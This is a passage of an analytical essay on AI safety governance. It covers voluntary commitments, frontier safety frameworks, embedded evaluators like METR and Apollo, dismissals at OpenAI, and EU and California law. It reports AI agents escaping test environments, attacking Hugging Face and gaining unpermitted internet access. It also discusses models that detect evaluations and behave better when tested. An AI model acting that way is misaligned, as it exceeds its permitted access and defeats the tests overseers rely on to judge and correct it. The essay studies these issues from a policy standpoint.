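There is very little evidence on which of these happens. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk surged around the time of Coxon's resignation, but there are several causal steps between attention and a change in what a company does. The effect of Bengio's appeal is also hard to evaluate, because OpenAI announced the next day that it had dismissed three safety researchers, and that news could have persuaded others to leave or keep quiet.

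People tend to leave when they think a company is becoming less careful, so a company that loses its safety staff and then has an accident might have had the accident anyway. It would help to know how long safety tests lasted and how often staff delayed a release before and after departures of different sizes, but companies mostly keep that information private.

Moving people into safety work avoids some of these problems, since it doesn't take anyone away from a company's safety team. Its value still depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

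### When AI does more of the research

Automation could make all three levers weaker, but perhaps not at first. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of a person's time and AI learns to do 80 of those hours of work. Each researcher can then run five projects in the time that one used to take. If there is enough compute for all of them, losing a researcher means losing five projects instead of one. If compute is scarce, the remaining researchers can probably use all of it, and the loss is small. Once AI can do the last 20 hours too, the number of human researchers hardly matters.

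OpenAI's research seems to be partly automated, since its agents do some of the work but people still choose the priorities. At this stage, automation probably reduces the value of an extra junior engineer and increases the value of someone who can tell which experiments are worth running. Policies that change total headcount, such as student visa rules, would then lose their effect sooner than policies that move a few senior people.

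Where researchers live may also matter less if most of the work happens in data centres. Ordinary technical hiring shows no sign of this yet. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studied 4,509 companies with staff in India and found that the effect of AI coding assistants on hiring did not differ significantly between India and the companies' home countries. The estimates are imprecise, though, and few of these workers are AI researchers.

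If AI research were fully automated, somebody would still have to decide how to divide compute between AI systems doing safety research and systems improving capability. A safety researcher with a say in that decision might influence far more work than one person could do, which is a reason to stay. But a company that no longer needs its researchers would lose less if they left, so those who hope to change its behaviour by threatening to resign have limited time to do so.

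## Whether testing and disclosure norms have changed what developers do

People who have no say over whom a frontier company employs can still influence what others expect it to test and disclose. They hope that such an evaluation norm will work along this path:

expectation → test → information → decision → lower risk

Any of these links can fail. A company might not run a test it promised, might keep the result to itself, or might learn something alarming and release the model anyway. In the invented testing example, a test lowers the probability of harm by five percentage points, but nobody has measured the real figure. Outsiders can check what a company publishes far more easily than they can find out why it made a decision, so there is much more evidence on the early links than on the later ones.

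### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes/no indicators. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

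The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Some promises did much better than others:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Have people attack the models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
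| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two values because the paper gives Palantir no marks in one place and full marks in another. The first row is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically.

Seven companies showed that they red-teamed their own models, and only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks on the White House's list. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

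A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, because only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. If companies had kept 80% of their promises and published proof for two thirds of those, the average score would still be 53%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing practices fitted the promises better. Those practices would then be a confounder, making companies more likely both to sign early and to score well, so the gap doesn't show that signing early made companies behave better. Inflection's score fits this explanation. It signed in the first round but scored 37%, below the later group's average, and it was the only one of the seven outside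 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

Nobody scored the companies on the audit's indicators before they signed, or scored similar companies that never signed. OpenAI would probably have red-teamed its models anyway, so it is unclear how much of the 53% is due to the promises.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks. Twelve did so and six did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, updated in 2026) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

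Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so the scores are more useful for comparing companies than for judging how safe any of them is. But the comparisons also depend on the method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scorers also work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

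Ten of the 12 companies explained fairly well how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Some commitments have weakened. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to letting outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. The final version, in August, dropped the first commitment, changed the second to "may notify", and left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. This doesn't show why xAI removed the thresholds, but the company could remove thresholds its model had exceeded, so they did not bind it.

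Anthropic's February 2026 revision removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Unlike xAI, Anthropic explained the change at length, which Stelling and colleagues count in its favour. The explanation helps outsiders judge the change, but the company is still free to do something it had previously ruled out.

Competition can weaken a norm even when no developer rewrites its framework. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's policy let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without those safeguards. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) found similar flexibility in OpenAI's framework in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. If several companies adopt such clauses, the least careful developer could set the standard for all of them.

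Stelling and colleagues caution that these findings cover only documents. A company may do more or less in private than it promises in public. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testing has moved to earlier stages of development since 2023. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI supported independent tests of early model versions before release. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and warned that testing before release was not enough by itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March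 2026)*.

In the summer of 2026, news broke that autonomous systems at OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, in October. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

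The terms differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
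| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model and monitoring records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own alignment tests | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers understand and fix their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it does not meet the September promise.

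Access to staff is the main complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

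Inside access has already given evaluators more precise information than one public claim provided. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of that report. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

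Readers have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable because rivals do learn from a leader's methods, but the redactions also mean that a regulator who wanted to base a rule on METR's conclusions could not check them from the public report.

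Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything. METR can still inform people who have some power over the company, such as its board or a government, so its value depends largely on whether they act.

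### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn where to look partly from employees, so a dispute at OpenAI is relevant here. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to OpenAI, as reported by the Associated Press, an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

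Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies, but the effect on other employees doesn't depend on that. People who believe that contact with an evaluator could get them fired will volunteer less information, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. A list of pre-approved contacts could help, because the people on it would know that they may speak, but it could also make everyone else more reluctant.

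### Looking for a test that changed a release

The clearest case of a test affecting a release is from May 2025. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 because it had promised to, and could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company therefore released it with stricter security and filters than any earlier model. The test results changed the conditions of the release but did not stop it, and whether the added protections prevented any harm is unknown.

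OpenAI responded more strongly to an incident than companies have usually responded to tests. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access. Alarming information can evidently stop work at a frontier company for a while, but in this case it came from an incident rather than a test, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation, not a release.

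A third case is harder to interpret. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July may have contributed, but the order of events doesn't show that they did. The previous model had scored 33%, so hacking ability still rose substantially.

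In other cases, it is hard to tell whether the test affected the decision at all. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

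Coggins and colleagues describe a worrying result that did not prevent a release. OpenAI released its o1 model after rating it "Medium" for its potential to help cause severe biological or chemical harm, and in 2025 it dropped that level from its framework. The framework also lets the chief executive reject the advice of the company's safety group or decide without it, although a board committee can reverse the decision. The paper's title overstates the finding, since no voluntary policy could guarantee anything in the paper's sense of the word, but the framework does leave a great deal to one person's judgement.

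Mengesha thinks companies should publish the thresholds that count as warnings and also how they would turn a warning into a decision. Under his proposal, AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans with a public authority for what they would do in specified emergencies, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to act. Nobody has tried this for AI. Companies would probably resist it, because vague plans leave them more room to negotiate and to react to competitors.

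### Why a good result may mean little

A company that acts on every test result can still make bad decisions if its tests are too easy or too narrow. Nine of the 12 frameworks contain no commitment to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three barely mention it. OpenAI's framework prioritizes three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues compare this with a list of 24 risk categories, which makes the choice look narrower than it is, because many of the 24 (such as unfair discrimination) are not the sudden, severe harms that the framework is meant to address. But the company still decides which risks to measure and how thoroughly to look for them.

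DeepMind's safety case may have tested for the wrong capability. DeepMind argued that a model would need stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm, partly because ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from doing so, and it then tested for stealth. Reviewers replied that a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and that a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they are little evidence of how often a model would try to do harm, but they suggest that it might not need much stealth to cause it. The reviewers could make this criticism only because DeepMind had published its argument, which is a point in favour of disclosure.

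A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Testers would see misbehaviour only 2% of the time. If the next model recognised 95% of tests, they would see 0.5% and might think it was safer, even though it misbehaved just as often in ordinary tasks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. This is one reason Apollo Research wants access to training and internal use, where evaluators can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour at work.

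### What legal force adds

Laws now refer to the frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply with these duties by signing a Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets specified criteria.

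The EU's powers are much stronger than California's. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

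It is too early to know whether these powers change behaviour. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply to the stage of development where these incidents happened. Investigating companies after they voluntarily disclose incidents might also lead others to disclose less, unless the penalty for hiding an incident is larger than the penalty for reporting it.

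Any improvement in late 2026 will be hard to attribute to the law. The EU's powers took effect at about the time of the Hugging Face attack, and within months the companies promised the White House they would work with outside evaluators. Any of the three could explain why evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

An older case suggests that a legal duty can get developers to publish documents more easily than it can get them to make stronger commitments. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

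Defenders of voluntary norms can reply that even norms that look weak at first make later laws easier to pass. Legislators in California could require companies to publish frameworks because several already had, which made it hard to argue that the task was impossible. The White House commitments were also meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues. This is a good argument, but voluntary promises can also persuade politicians that they don't need to legislate, as the AI Safety Camp team assumed in its model of how regulation develops.

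A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Legislators can limit this effect by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU's Code does. If companies' frameworks become vaguer in California after the first fines but their commitments under the Code do not, that would be fairly good evidence that minimum requirements keep companies from promising less.
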